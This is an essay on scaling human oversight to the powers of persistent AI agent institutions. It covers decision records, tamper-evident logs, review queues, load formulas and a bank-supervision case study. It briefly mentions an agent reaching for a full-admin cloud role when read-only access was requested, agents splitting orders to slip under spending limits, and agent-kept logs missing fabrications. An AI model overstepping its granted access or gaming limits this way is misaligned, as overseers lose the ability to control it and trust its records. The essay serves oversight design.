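# Matching oversight capacity to the growing authority of AI institutions

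## AI institutions, their authority and the records that review depends on

An AI institution is a lasting arrangement of AI agents that keeps state, acts through tools and can change what it is able to do later. An agent is a program built around a language model that takes actions as well as writing text, such as running commands, sending email, editing files or paying bills. Keeping state means that last week's notes, open orders and saved passwords affect what the agents do today. Whoever is responsible for such an institution has to check some of what it does. This gets harder as the institution gains powers, because reviewers have more to check in the same working hours. Matching oversight capacity to authority means keeping the amount of checking in proportion to the institution's powers.

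Some early AI institutions are small businesses. Around the middle of 2025, the company Andon Labs installed an AI-operated vending machine at the San Francisco office of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that the experiment had grown into AI-run stores and cafes within about a year. According to the news site blooloop, Luna, the agent in charge of one store, had a corporate credit card, a phone number, email, internet access and a view through the security cameras. Luna could not physically paint walls or stop thieves, so it expanded what the store could do by posting job listings, holding phone interviews and hiring staff.

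*AI Space Physics* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) states the oversight problem in terms of such changes. The paper is a theoretical proposal that defines terms, lays down laws and derives consequences, and it reports no measurements from a deployed system. "Physics" in the title refers to rules about which changes are valid. The paper's definition has three layers. The bottom layer is any process that keeps state, reacts to what it observes outside, can act on the outside and runs for many steps without a person triggering each one, which includes an ordinary scheduling program. The next layer adds a generative model, the stored material it works on and a boundary where policy applies. The top layer adds the ability to revise its own objectives under set rules, or to expand its own agents, tools or permissions.

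Size is not the test. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes a team of 1,000 agents that shared a database and spent 28.7 hours producing a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's staff chose the number of agents, their roles and their tools beforehand and gave them no internet access, so the team had little room to enlarge what it could do in the world. A shop with one agent and a credit card may have more. (The term also has another use: in Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, institutions are the arrangements that govern how populations of agents interact.)

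A company's purchasing office might consist of AI agents that work for months, with one comparing suppliers, another placing orders and a third chasing late deliveries. The office's *authority* is everything it is permitted and equipped to do in the outside world. If it holds a credential for paying suppliers, it has the authority to pay them even in a month when it pays nobody. An *authority expansion* is a change that increases what the institution can do later, such as a new tool, credential or agent, or a looser rule. A *high-risk action* is a use of existing authority serious enough to need review, such as a large payment.

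### Three kinds of change

Romanchuk and Bondar distinguish between an immediate outside effect, a structural change and a rule change. Paying an invoice is an outside effect. Adding a tool, a credential, an agent or a connection between agents is a structural change. A rule change widens what the institution may do with the equipment it already has. These categories can overlap. For example, an agent that buys a software subscription and gains a new tool with it produces both an outside effect and a structural change.

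Romanchuk and Bondar count a change as structural if any of the lists of tools, capabilities, agents and connections differs before and after it. They make this test deliberately broad and accept that it will catch reshuffles that add no authority. Read literally, it even catches the removal of a tool, so somebody has to filter out changes that add no authority later.

Rule changes are harder to test for, because nothing visible has moved. The paper compares possible futures instead. An institution's *reach* is the set of sequences of outside events that it has some chance of producing within a fixed number of steps, H, under any strategy its rules permit. A change of rules counts as an expansion when everything else stays fixed and the new set contains the old one and more:

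$$\text{Reach}_H(\text{after}) \supsetneq \text{Reach}_H(\text{before})$$

Nobody can compute this set exactly for a real system, as the paper concedes, so the test is approximate in practice. It also depends on how finely the operator describes events. Suppose the purchasing office raises the largest order that an agent may place alone from 1,000 to 5,000 dollars. If the operator describes every order only as "a payment", the set is the same before and after the change. The test detects the higher limit only if the operator has put large and small payments in different risk classes.

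Both kinds of expansion are common in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) covers a coding agent that asks its user before running commands. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule letting some shell commands run without asking, and most of those rules were broad enough to permit practically any command. At some point, 62% had switched the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again", which is a small rule change. The article also describes an attempted structural change. When asked to set up read-only access to billing, the agent tried to use a cloud role with full administrative control, and an automatic check stopped it.

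People make such changes too. Between two phases of its shopkeeping experiment, Anthropic gave the agent in charge new instructions, new tools and new agents to work with. The formal tests compare only the states before and after a change, so their results don't depend on who made the expansion.

An example from Romanchuk and Bondar shows why they want structural changes reviewed. An agent starts with no means of payment and no credential for deploying software. It installs a privileged payment connector and attaches a deployment credential, but uses neither. Nothing has changed in the outside world, so an overseer who watches only for outside effects would take this for routine configuration. But the lists of tools and capabilities have changed, which makes the event a structural change. Under the paper's rules, it needs a decision and a record before the new authority exists.

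There is a reasonable case for waiting to check until the first payment, when a reviewer can see the amount and the payee. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) proposes to apply governance where an agent produces an irreversible side effect, much as human institutions have governed physicians, judges and financial officers at the point of action. Under that approach, reviewers would probably check the first payment but not the connector's installation. This works well if they check every payment. If they check only large ones, a connector that nobody examined can send any number of small payments, and reviewers will have missed their one chance, at installation, to ask whether the office should be paying anyone.

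Existing tools do not make that moment easy to catch. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that many mechanisms for persistent agents are good at writing, organising and retrieving stored state but weak on authority, provenance, auditing and rollback.

### Decide, record, act

In Romanchuk and Bondar's scheme every outside effect and every expansion passes through a single decision point, which they call the membrane. It gives one of three answers: allow, reject or hold. The order is fixed. The decision comes first, then the record, then the action. A *witness record* is a tamper-evident entry that ties a decision to the exact action it allowed, refused or held. The paper states four laws about these records:

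- Every outside effect and every authority expansion has a decision and a witness record bound to it.
- No effect or expansion reaches completion by a route that avoids the decision point.
- Decision, record and effect form one indivisible step, so that there is never a moment when the effect exists and the record does not.
- Anyone who has the record, the version of the policy then in force and the agreed summary of the context can rerun the decision and get the same answer.

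The third law rules out the common practice of acting first and logging afterwards, where a crash between the two leaves a payment with no record of who allowed it. The fourth applies only to recovering the answer (allow, reject or hold), not the agent's reasoning.

These laws define what governing an institution would require. Romanchuk and Bondar say they are not claiming that real deployments obey the laws, and that obeying them would not by itself make an institution safe. The guarantees also depend on the operator having listed every route to the outside, because missing even one is enough to break the second law. The paper lists eight: network traffic, shared files, running code, money, software deployment, communication, starting new agents and making new connections.

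Tamper-evidence is the easier part to build. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), an authorisation system for agents, every decision about a tool adds a row to a log, and each row carries a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the content does. The hash of row n is

$$h_n = \text{SHA-256}(h_{n-1},\, n,\, r_n)$$

where r_n is the content of the row. Because each fingerprint includes the one before it, editing or deleting an old row breaks the chain from that point on, and a checking program reports the first break. Somebody with enough access could still rewrite the whole log and recompute every hash. To catch that, the operator has to have stored the latest hash somewhere out of the rewriter's reach.

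A valid hash chain does not show that a log is complete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves under an explicit model that signatures and hash chains cannot reveal an event that was never logged. In a constructed case, an agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails with attachments, while the mail gateway shows four. Zhao also cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues in which a hash chain over the log kept by an agent's own software flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. An institution therefore can't show from its own log that nothing bypassed the decision point. Reviewers need to compare that log with a second record from a source the agents do not control.

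### Writing a record and examining it

Machines write these records very cheaply. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, built a recording layer and timed it over 20,000 operations. Depending on the type of operation, the median time to check and record it was between 12.5 and 81.6 millionths of a second, and the average record took up 524 bytes. For an agent's outward actions the median was 22.1 millionths of a second, so a thousand such records cost about 22 milliseconds of computing. A person who spent two minutes on each would need 33 hours. (The timings leave out checks that require a call to a language model, which are much slower, but the gap would survive a large correction.)

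How much reviewers can achieve in those hours depends on what the record contains. Shah and Kathrotia want each record to include the time, the component that acted, the person responsible, the approval relied on and how often the agents have already used it, fingerprints of the inputs and outputs, and the results of any checks. In 120 runs with planted faults, a log of tool calls alone was enough to identify the step that caused the fault 16.7% of the time, and the full record was enough 98.3% of the time. They designed the record with such faults in mind, so the second figure probably overstates how well it works, but a difference that large suggests that careful reading can't make up for a sparse log. Manheim and Homewood (2025) make the general point in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that auditing logs for past errors works only if the auditor can tell from them what happened.

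The EU's AI Act also separates writing records from examining them. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging. Article 14 requires that overseers can understand a system's limitations and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. As Zhao notes, these duties apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I.

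*Witness discipline* is the practice of making no consequential change without a decision and a witness record fixed beforehand, and of examining those records in time to act on them. The four laws ensure only the first part. The decision point can be a program, so an institution could satisfy all four laws without any person ever reading a record. For the second part, Romanchuk and Bondar add a separate capacity-planning rule that review work must not, on average, arrive faster than reviewers can do it. They warn that witness discipline otherwise decays as a backlog builds up.

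### Two queues

*Review load* is the amount of review that arriving work requires per period at the required depth, measured in reviewer time or number of items. *Oversight capacity*, or review bandwidth, is the amount of work reviewers can do per period at that depth. The *backlog* is the items still awaiting review. Romanchuk and Bondar count authority expansions and high-risk actions as the items that need review, and model a single backlog.

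For anyone sizing the work it helps to split that backlog in two. The *approval queue* holds items that wait for review before they take effect. The *record-review queue* holds items that have already taken effect and whose records await examination. Manheim and Homewood draw a similar line between control, which acts before or during an operation to prevent failures, and oversight, which mostly looks back to detect and repair them. ("Oversight capacity" here covers the reviewer time that both queues draw on.)

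Delay causes different harm in the approval queue than in the record-review queue. If the purchasing office's new payment connector waits a week for approval, suppliers wait and the company is annoyed, but no unreviewed payment goes out. If the connector is already live and its record waits a week for review, the office can pay anyone until someone checks the record.

OpenAI's *Release notes* (2026) describe a simple approval queue. Before a personal agent pays for something through OpenAI's Wallet feature, the user sees the merchant, items, total and card, and authorises the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan. In the 1,000-agent team that Martin describes, software did the reviewing. A classifier screened shell commands and file edits before letting them through, and a second program later reviewed everything the agents had done.

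An empty approval queue is weak evidence that review took place. *Nominal review* is approval given without the understanding it is supposed to express, and it looks the same as real review in a log. Anthropic found that users approve 97% of the coding agent's requests to run a command but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Most commands are harmless, so the 97% alone doesn't prove carelessness. A *seeded error* is a known fault placed among real items to measure how many faults reviewers catch. It can distinguish nominal review from real review. Anthropic paid for such a study, in which a research vendor replaced one permission request in each tester's session with a plainly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it.

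## Why review has to keep pace with authority

Reviewers who examine every record properly this month may not manage it next month if the agents gain new powers in between. The argument that review has to keep pace has four premises:

1. A new power creates one-off review work, because somebody has to decide whether the institution should have it.
2. A power that the institution already holds keeps creating work, because agents use it for high-risk actions.
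3. Reviewers have a limited number of hours.
4. Authority that nobody has reviewed can do harm before anyone notices.

If these premises are all true, whoever runs a growing institution has to increase oversight capacity, limit the institution's authority, or check less and accept the risk. Doing nothing amounts to checking less, because unexamined items still pile up. Few people would reject any of the premises outright. Most disagreement is about how quickly the work grows and how much of it reviewers can safely skip.

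### Where the work comes from

Romanchuk and Bondar model the number of items that arrive for review in one time step as

$$A_t = \alpha\,[\Delta X_{\text{risk}}(t)]_+ + \beta\, C_t^{\text{high}}$$

X_risk is a risk-weighted score for what the institution could do within a fixed number of steps, and ΔX_risk is the change in that score. The plus sign means only increases count. C^high is the number of high-risk actions in the step, and α and β convert the score increase and the action count into review items. Under this formula, an institution that gains no powers and takes no high-risk actions creates no review work, however long it runs.

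The first term depends on how fast an institution's authority is growing, not on how much it already has. An institution that adds powers at a constant rate creates a constant amount of approval work, which a team of fixed size could handle indefinitely. The second term requires capacity to grow if an institution with more powers also takes more high-risk actions. Romanchuk and Bondar don't derive that link, but it seems a safe assumption for most institutions.

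Suppose, for illustration, that the purchasing office gains two powers a week. Deciding whether to grant each one takes three hours, and reviewing the high-risk actions taken under each power in use takes 15 minutes a week. The decisions take six hours every week, but the reviews grow from half an hour in the first week to 13 hours in week 26 and 26 hours in week 52. The total therefore rises from 6.5 hours a week to 32. If the office began retiring one old power for each new one, the total would stop rising. If it gained powers at an increasing rate, the workload would grow faster and faster, and few employers add staff at an increasing rate.

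Romanchuk and Bondar also give a planning rule that compares increases with increases:

$$\Delta X_{\text{risk}}(t) \le k\,\Delta \text{ObsCap}(t)$$

ObsCap is oversight capacity, and k converts it into the units of the risk score. Applied at every step, the rule is stricter than necessary, because it would forbid any new power in a week when nobody joined the review team, even if the existing reviewers were idle. The paper's explanation is looser, with a backlog building up when the inequality fails for enough steps in a row. On that reading, a team can use up its spare review capacity before it has to add more.

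### How quickly the work is growing

No one publishes a count of how often AI institutions gain authority, so the evidence on growth is indirect. Some of it comes from measuring what agents can do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks, or grows roughly tenfold a year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

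A time horizon measures ability rather than authority. But even if an operator holds an institution's authority fixed while its models improve, an agent that can work alone for the equivalent of three working days can do much more with the same credential than one that stalls after an hour. A person also has fewer natural points at which to check its work.

The other part concerns volume. In an article on its internal software, Anthropic (2026) reports that it merged (accepted into its shared code) an average of about 2,500 changes a day in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day as of September. The second number is probably closer to a peak than to an average. In *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces the company's chart and describes about 17,000 merges a day in early September, with a high of 30,401 on September 9. Even at 17,000, the daily rate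 had grown nearly sevenfold in about four months.

Anthropic expects the growth to continue, and says that each bottleneck it removes immediately leads to more code. This complicates planning for review, which is also a bottleneck. A team that doubles its reviewing speed may then receive twice as much work.

Anthropic is an extreme case, since it builds the models and its engineers use them heavily. Growth at the business-software company Salesforce looks much slower. According to The Decoder's *Salesforce claims AI agents cut a 231-day migration to 13 days*, merged code changes per developer rose 79% in the year to April 2026, and completed work items rose 50.8%. Most code changes are neither authority expansions nor high-risk actions. The figures show that the activity reviewers must handle can multiply within months, though it may not do so everywhere, and the serious actions may grow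 more slowly than the rest.

More work need not mean more review if the quality of the work also improves, as it is doing. According to an Anthropic report quoted on the link blog skybrian-links, many of the company's staff believe that code written by its Claude models was worse than human code in late 2025, is now roughly as good, and will be better within the year. The same report says that a typical engineer in the second quarter of 2026 merged code at eight times the 2024 rate, directing and reviewing the work instead of typing it. If the number of changes increases 6.8-fold, the share with faults has to fall by about 85% to keep the number of faults from rising. Models may well improve that much, but an operator can find out only by examining a sample of the work.

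Models are also more accurate on some kinds of task than others. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) covers two of METR's tests of judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Checking that an invoice matches an order closely resembles the tasks models do well. Deciding whether the purchasing office should be able to open credit accounts in the company's name is probably more like METR's judgment tests. So better models are a good reason to spend less time reviewing routine actions, but a weaker reason to spend less time reviewing new powers.

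### What a reviewer cannot reconstruct

Romanchuk and Bondar prove that if an institution's inner workings become complicated fast enough, a reviewer cannot infer them from what the institution does in the outside world, so a reviewer short of time cannot watch only those outside actions.

Their proof counts possibilities. Suppose that outside events come in a finite number of kinds, |Σ_b|, and that at most κ events occur per step. An observer then receives at most R bits of information per step, where

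$$R \le \kappa \log_2 |\Sigma_b|$$

After t steps, the observer can tell apart at most 2^{Rt} histories. Suppose also that the number of internal states the institution might be in, including its notes, plans and unfinished work, eventually reaches at least

$$2^{(R+\delta)t}$$

for some δ greater than zero. There are then more possible states than histories. By the pigeonhole principle (if there are more pigeons than holes, some hole contains two pigeons), at least two different states must produce the same history. No amount of cleverness would let the observer tell them apart from outside.

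For example, with 16 kinds of event and one event per step, R is 4 bits. After ten steps there are 2^40 possible histories, about a trillion. If the number of possible states multiplies by 32 (5 bits) each step, there are 2^50 possible states after ten steps, an average of 1,024 per history. In one of those states, the purchasing office might be about to split a large order into small ones that each fall below its spending limit.

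The proof depends heavily on the growth assumption. A machine with fixed storage has a fixed number of states, so it cannot satisfy the assumption forever, but an institution that keeps adding storage and agents might satisfy it for as long as matters in practice. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that branching tasks and repeated tool use can produce such growth, but they do not measure it in a real system. They also note that the problem may weaken if internal growth is bounded or oversight capacity grows at a comparable rate. Most of the 1,024 states in the example would differ in ways that do not matter, such as the wording of a note.

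The result also covers only what an observer can learn from outside events. Someone who reads the agents' notes learns more, but reading them takes time. Romanchuk and Bondar conclude that reviewers should concentrate on decisions about actions and new powers, which are visible, instead of trying to reconstruct what is going on inside the agents. That seems right, and it makes skipping review of those decisions riskier. A reviewer who did not examine the payment connector when the office installed it cannot count on working out later, from the payments alone, what the agents intend to do with it.

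Extra hours of review help only if the reviewers can judge what they see. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compared six existing arrangements for governing AI, from sentencing tools to the voluntary commitments of leading laboratories. Rost argues that as the gap in ability between a system and its overseers widens, checks that require overseers to follow the system's reasoning weaken most. Checks that let them intervene from outside, such as by halting the system, hold up better. Rost offers this pattern as a hypothesis because one person assigned all the ratings and the laboratories with the most capable systems also had the weakest institutions.

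Separate safeguards can fail together if they rely on the same oversight capacity. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) considers a hypothetical superintelligent authority and finds that checks which normally work independently start to degrade at the same time for this reason. An ordinary institution can have a milder version of this problem. If the same two people handle a purchasing office's approval step, monthly audit and complaints address, a busy month weakens all three.

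### Whether someone can undo the damage later

Many agent actions are reversible. The purchasing office can cancel an order, and an administrator can revoke a credential in a minute. Holding every such action for approval would be wasteful, and reversibility is a good reason to move an item from the approval queue to the record-review queue. But somebody still has to notice a mistake while there is time to undo it. If a supplier ships three days after an order is placed and the reviewers are two weeks behind, they won't catch a mistaken order in time to cancel it.

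Revoking an AI agent's payment credential stops future payments but does not recover earlier ones. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* points out that an agent can combine several decision points into one continuous sequence, so the chance to intervene has passed before a person sees the result. The useful measure is therefore how long an action stays reversible compared with how long review takes.

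### Silicon Valley Bank

Bank supervisors have faced a similar problem with human institutions. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) had about $212 billion in assets when it failed in March 2023. The failure cost the US Deposit Insurance Fund an estimated $16.1 billion, as beSpacific reported. The Federal Reserve was the bank's main federal supervisor, and in April 2023 it published a review of its own work. It groups banks by size and holds larger ones to stricter standards, so SVB was supposed to be supervised more closely as it grew.

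| Date | The bank | Its supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2021 | Tripled in size | Until early 2021, applied the approach for banks of $10–100 billion |
| February–March 2021 | Entered the group for banks of $100 billion or more | Expanded the team from about 8 people to 20 |
| May 2021 | Still growing | Rated its liquidity "Strong" |
| November 2021 | Had basic weaknesses in managing liquidity | Issued six findings but left the rating satisfactory |
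| July–August 2022 | Came under enhanced standards and repeatedly failed its own liquidity stress tests | Downgraded the bank for the first time since at least 2017 |
| March 2023 | Lost over $40 billion of deposits in one day | Had 31 findings open and an enforcement agreement still undelivered |

The team grew 2.5-fold while the bank tripled, so headcount nearly kept up, but delays were a bigger problem. The new team needed considerable time to make its first assessments, and the Federal Reserve Board's staff postponed the first ratings under the large-bank system by six months, to August 2022. The earlier examiners were probably also short on experience, because they generally came from pools that handled smaller and simpler banks.

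Supervisors also saw problems that they didn't get the bank to fix. In their 2020, 2021 and 2022 examinations, they identified weaknesses in how SVB managed interest-rate risk, but they didn't issue a formal finding until November 2022. They spent more than seven months preparing an informal enforcement agreement, and the bank failed before they delivered it. SVB's management expected to lose another $100 billion the day after the $40 billion outflow. Reviewers who need months to act can't count on stopping harm that happens in two days.

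SVB's good record as a smaller bank made matters worse, because its satisfactory ratings led the new team to assume that it was well managed. In November 2021 staff doubted whether they could reasonably change a rating they had given only in July. The record came from a smaller bank under a lighter regime, so it was weak evidence about the larger one. It is still reasonable to review an institution more lightly once it has done well for a while, and a Utah pilot of AI prescribing loosens physicians' checks in stages on this principle. Similarly, a year of faultless small orders is a good reason for the purchasing office's reviewers to spend less time on small orders, but it is weak evidence of how the office would handle a new power to sign leases.

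Better-paced supervision might not have saved SVB, because much else went wrong there. The Federal Reserve's review first blames the bank's board and managers, who removed hedges against rising interest rates and changed the assumptions in their model when the bank breached its risk limits. Executive pay included no measure of risk. The review also blames a policy change that lowered standards and made supervisors less assertive.

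People disagree about whether supervisors lacked resources or misdirected them. Financial Advisor's *Fed Bosses Steered Examiners Away From Probing Problems Like SVB* reports that an emphasis on "efficiency" sometimes overrode supervisors' discretion and that regional officials pressed for more resources for banks with unusual risks. Randal Quarles, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision until October 2021, later denied that there was ever a policy initiative to scrutinise supervisory hours. Testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023) argued that examiners already had considerable tools and needed to focus on core financial risks. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) found that the supervisory approach had not evolved with the bank's risk profile, and recommended considering adjustments for size, complexity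 and rapid growth.

The Federal Reserve (2023) wrote its review in under seven weeks and acknowledged that a longer review might reach different conclusions. A bank's assets are also only a rough measure of its authority. Even so, the timeline supports the concern that oversight can fall behind, because supervision expanded too late and too slowly to make the bank change course. The timeline offers little evidence that the right number of supervisors would have been enough.

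### More assurance, with or without more reviewers

As an AI institution gains authority, it needs more *assurance*, meaning well-founded confidence that reviewers would catch a harmful change in time to respond. A fixed ratio of reviewers to agents is a poor way to get it, because an institution's authority does not depend on how many agents it has, as the 1,000-agent Fermat team illustrates. Splitting one agent's job among ten might leave the institution's authority almost unchanged.

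Stanford Law School's essay offers a better way to state the gap. Its term *accountability elasticity* describes how far an institution's ability to explain its decisions, step in, hear challenges and correct mistakes increases when its operations expand. The essay gives no formula, but the usual one from economics would be

$$E = \frac{\text{percentage change in accountability capacity}}{\text{percentage change in operational capacity}}$$

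An elasticity of 1 means that oversight grows in proportion to operations, and a value near 0 means that operations grow while oversight barely changes. A low value can be acceptable. If a purchasing office's growth is all in tiny orders from approved suppliers, it may need hardly any more scrutiny, so it makes sense to weight operational growth by risk.

The choice of numerator matters even more. Measured by headcount, SVB's supervision grew 150% while its assets grew 200%, an elasticity of 0.75. That looks respectable, even though the bank collapsed. A measure based on how quickly supervisors got problems corrected would have looked far worse. The essay gives the example of the health insurer Cigna, whose physicians reportedly denied claims in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Doubling the headcount at that speed would have added practically no scrutiny.

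The essay suggests a test that needs no calculation. If use of the system increased a hundredfold, who would review the additional decisions, who could stop the system, and who could investigate a failure, correct its source and answer to the person affected? The purchasing office could meet some of these needs with few extra people. A spending cap can stop payments at any volume, and software can screen routine orders, though someone then has to check the software. Disputes are harder to scale because a supplier who believes the office has wrongly dropped it will want a person to look at its case, even if the agents dropped a thousand suppliers in one batch.

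## Counting the changes that need review

An operator can't tell whether reviewers are keeping up without counting the work that reaches them. To do this, the operator lists every channel through which the institution can act on the outside world, logs each change to the institution's tools, credentials, agents, connections and rules, weights each change by risk, and converts the weights into review items. The operator adds high-risk actions to the count separately because they use authority the institution already has.

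### Listing channels and logging changes

The purchasing office's operator could start by writing down what the office has under each of the eight types of channel that Romanchuk and Bondar list. Email to suppliers goes under communication, and the payment credential goes under money. Some entries are easy to miss. For example, if the finance department's software pays whatever appears in a shared spreadsheet, permission to edit that spreadsheet is also a way to spend money.

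The list soon goes out of date. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) points out that nobody can specify the system's boundary at design time, because agents can discover other agents and tools while they run. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026), a proposal for financial institutions, therefore has software rescan the agents' configuration files regularly and after every committed change. If an agent depends on a system that is missing from the inventory, a person has to look at it before the agent can run.

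In *AgentRiskBOM*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) propose a format for such an inventory. It records each agent's tools, permissions, credentials, approval gates, delegation and logging in a file that a program can compare with the previous version. They described 13 open-source agents in this format and made 33 changes to the descriptions, such as adding a tool or removing an approval gate. The program detected all 33 and identified the type of each. This was an easy test, since every change was to a field that the program compares. The result suggests that logging changes is simple once somebody has recorded what the agents have, but the program can't detect a credential that nobody declared.

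Cloud providers that serve the US government already have to log and sort their changes. FedRAMP, the programme that certifies them, requires providers to evaluate every potentially significant change and keep an auditable record of the evaluation. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) sets out three types:

| Type of change | Examples | Notice to customers |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Refreshing access tokens, updating firewall rules | None |
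| Adaptive | Adding a model to an AI service that already has approval | Within 10 business days after finishing |
| Transformative | Adding or removing a critical outside service | 30 and 10 business days before starting, then within 5 after finishing and 5 after verification |

Sorting changes this way spares reviewers from checking many token refreshes. The purchasing office's operator still shouldn't copy the categories directly. A new firewall rule is maintenance for a cloud provider, but it could open a new network channel for the office's agents. Under FedRAMP's rules, providers also classify their own changes, and the office would be unwise to let its agents do the same.

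### From an ideal measure to a workable sum

Romanchuk and Bondar define an ideal measure of authority as the greatest risk-weighted activity that the institution could be expected to produce within H steps:

$$\mu_H = \sup_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} w(e_t)\right]$$

Here e_t is the outside event at step t, w is its risk weight (zero if nothing happens), and π is a strategy that the rules permit. For each strategy, the expectation averages over chance outcomes, such as how suppliers respond, and the supremum is the highest of these averages. The measure does not depend on what the agents are inclined to do, so it includes powers they don't use.

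Searching over strategies is difficult. With 20 possible actions at each step, there are about ten trillion sequences of ten actions, and a strategy can also react to events, whose probabilities the operator would need. Romanchuk and Bondar suggest searching only strategies up to some level of complexity, then raising that level to check whether the answer changes much. A restricted search can only underestimate the true maximum, because it may miss a damaging plan more complicated than the limit allows.

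For everyday use they offer a substitute that needs no search over strategies. The operator draws a map of every agent, tool and outside party that carries authority, with links showing who can delegate to or communicate with whom. The substitute adds up everything that the institution can reach within a set number of links:

$$\mu^{\text{proxy}} = \sum_{v\ \text{reachable}} w_v \, \chi_v \, \nu_v$$

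Each component v has a risk weight w, a trust factor χ between 0 and 1, and a remaining validity ν between 0 and 1, such as the share of a credential's lifetime that is left. Romanchuk and Bondar present this sum as a diagnostic and do not claim it is complete.

In one invented week, the purchasing office gains a payment connector and a messaging tool. The connector has a risk weight of 10, a trust factor of 0.8 and half its validity left, and the messaging tool has a risk weight of 2, full trust and half its validity left:

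$$10 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 = 4 \qquad\qquad 2 \times 1 \times 0.5 = 1$$

The office's authority therefore rises by 5 units that week.

A new connection can add as much to the sum as a new tool. If the office's agents gain a link to a finance agent that can take out loans, that agent and its tools enter the sum, even though the office has installed nothing. A rule change such as a higher spending limit adds nothing to the map, so it doesn't affect the sum unless somebody also raises the risk weight of the ordering tool.

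The operator chooses the weights. Narayanan and Nagaraj give a tool a weight of 0.5 if it only reads internal data, 1 if it reads outside data, 2.5 if it makes reversible changes, and 5 if it makes irreversible changes, such as wire transfers. A document indexer with 60 tools that only read internal data therefore scores 30, the same as an agent with six tools that wire money. To correct for this, they cap each agent's tool score at 20 and combine it with ratings of impact and autonomy, which puts the indexer in the lowest risk tier.

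That cap is sensible for ranking agents but would be a mistake in a count of changes. Once an agent has reached the cap, giving it a wire-transfer tool doesn't raise its tool score, so the change shows up only if a person revises the impact rating. Lowering the weight for harmless read-only tools would probably work better here.

Scores like these are also better for ranking than for measuring. Dutta and Moharir scored their 13 agents with two different formulas. The rankings had a correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean the same order, but the formulas gave the same risk label to only 46% of the agents. Planning review capacity requires knowing how much work a change creates, not just which of two changes is bigger. The number of review items per unit therefore has to come from experience with each institution. Romanchuk and Bondar suggest calibrating it from incidents, near misses, staged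 attacks and measured review delays.

### Where the sum misleads

The trust factor can make a poorly controlled component look less risky than it is. Romanchuk and Bondar use it to reduce the contribution of anything the institution reaches indirectly or controls weakly. Suppose an outside vendor runs the payment connector and the office can't switch it off. Cutting the trust factor from 0.8 to 0.2 for that reason reduces the connector's contribution from 4 units to 1 and shrinks its share of review, even though a connector the office can't stop needs more review. The discount makes sense if the factor represents the chance that the agents can use the component. An operator who reads it that way should account for weak control in the risk weight, where it raises the total.

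Remaining validity causes a similar problem. A payment credential with an hour left counts for almost nothing, yet an agent could empty an account in that hour. Validity also falls over time, and the load formula counts only the net increase in authority, so 5 units lost from ageing credentials could cancel the 5 units that the office gained. The formula would then show no approval work in the week when the payment connector arrived. Renewing the connector's credential later would add 4 units without giving the agents any new power. It is safer to add up new grants one by one, ignore ageing, and treat a renewal as routine if its scope hasn't changed.

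The test for a structural change flags removed tools as well as new ones, but software can filter out many of the removals. The cloud provider AWS offers a check that compares an updated permission policy with the existing one and reports whether the update allows any new access. Retiring an old messaging tool would allow none, so a reviewer wouldn't need to spend time on it.

But some removals need review. Dutta and Moharir's changes to their agents included removing approval gates and disabling logging, and FedRAMP puts the removal of a critical outside service in its most serious category. A better filter would flag any change that expands what the agents can do or reduces what reviewers can see.

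The hardest weakness to fix is that a large expansion can arrive in small steps. Romanchuk and Bondar suggest flagging a change when it is large relative to the authority that the institution already has:

$$\frac{\mu(\text{after}) - \mu(\text{before})}{\max(1,\ \mu(\text{before}))} > \varepsilon$$

With a threshold of 5% and existing authority of 100 units, a single expansion of 20 units sets off the flag, but five expansions of 4 units each do not, because each adds 4% or less. This can happen without anyone splitting changes on purpose. An office that starts at 100 units and adds 5 a week never exceeds 5% in any week, but after a year it has 360 units. The threshold also allows larger expansions as authority grows, so an institution with 1,000 units can add 50 at a time without setting off the flag.

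If a program decides on each change, a person might never review their combined effect. Comparing each change with a fixed reference mostly solves this problem. In an example from AWS, software tests whether each proposed change permits more than a reference policy does. Small changes then add up until one fails the test. The operator should update the reference only after a person has reviewed everything added since it was last set.

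### How much effort one item takes

A count of items measures work well only if the items take similar effort. A request to message one supplier may take a reviewer five minutes, while a request to open credit accounts with forty could take a day. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) addresses this problem for patent offices, courts and journals that face growing numbers of AI-assisted submissions. Naito defines load as the number of submissions multiplied by the reviewer time each one needs, and proposes estimating that time from features a program can count, without judging the content.

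For each feature, the program divides the item's count by the median count in a fixed set of past items, which gives x. It then computes

$$S = \prod_i \max(1, x_i)^{w_i}$$

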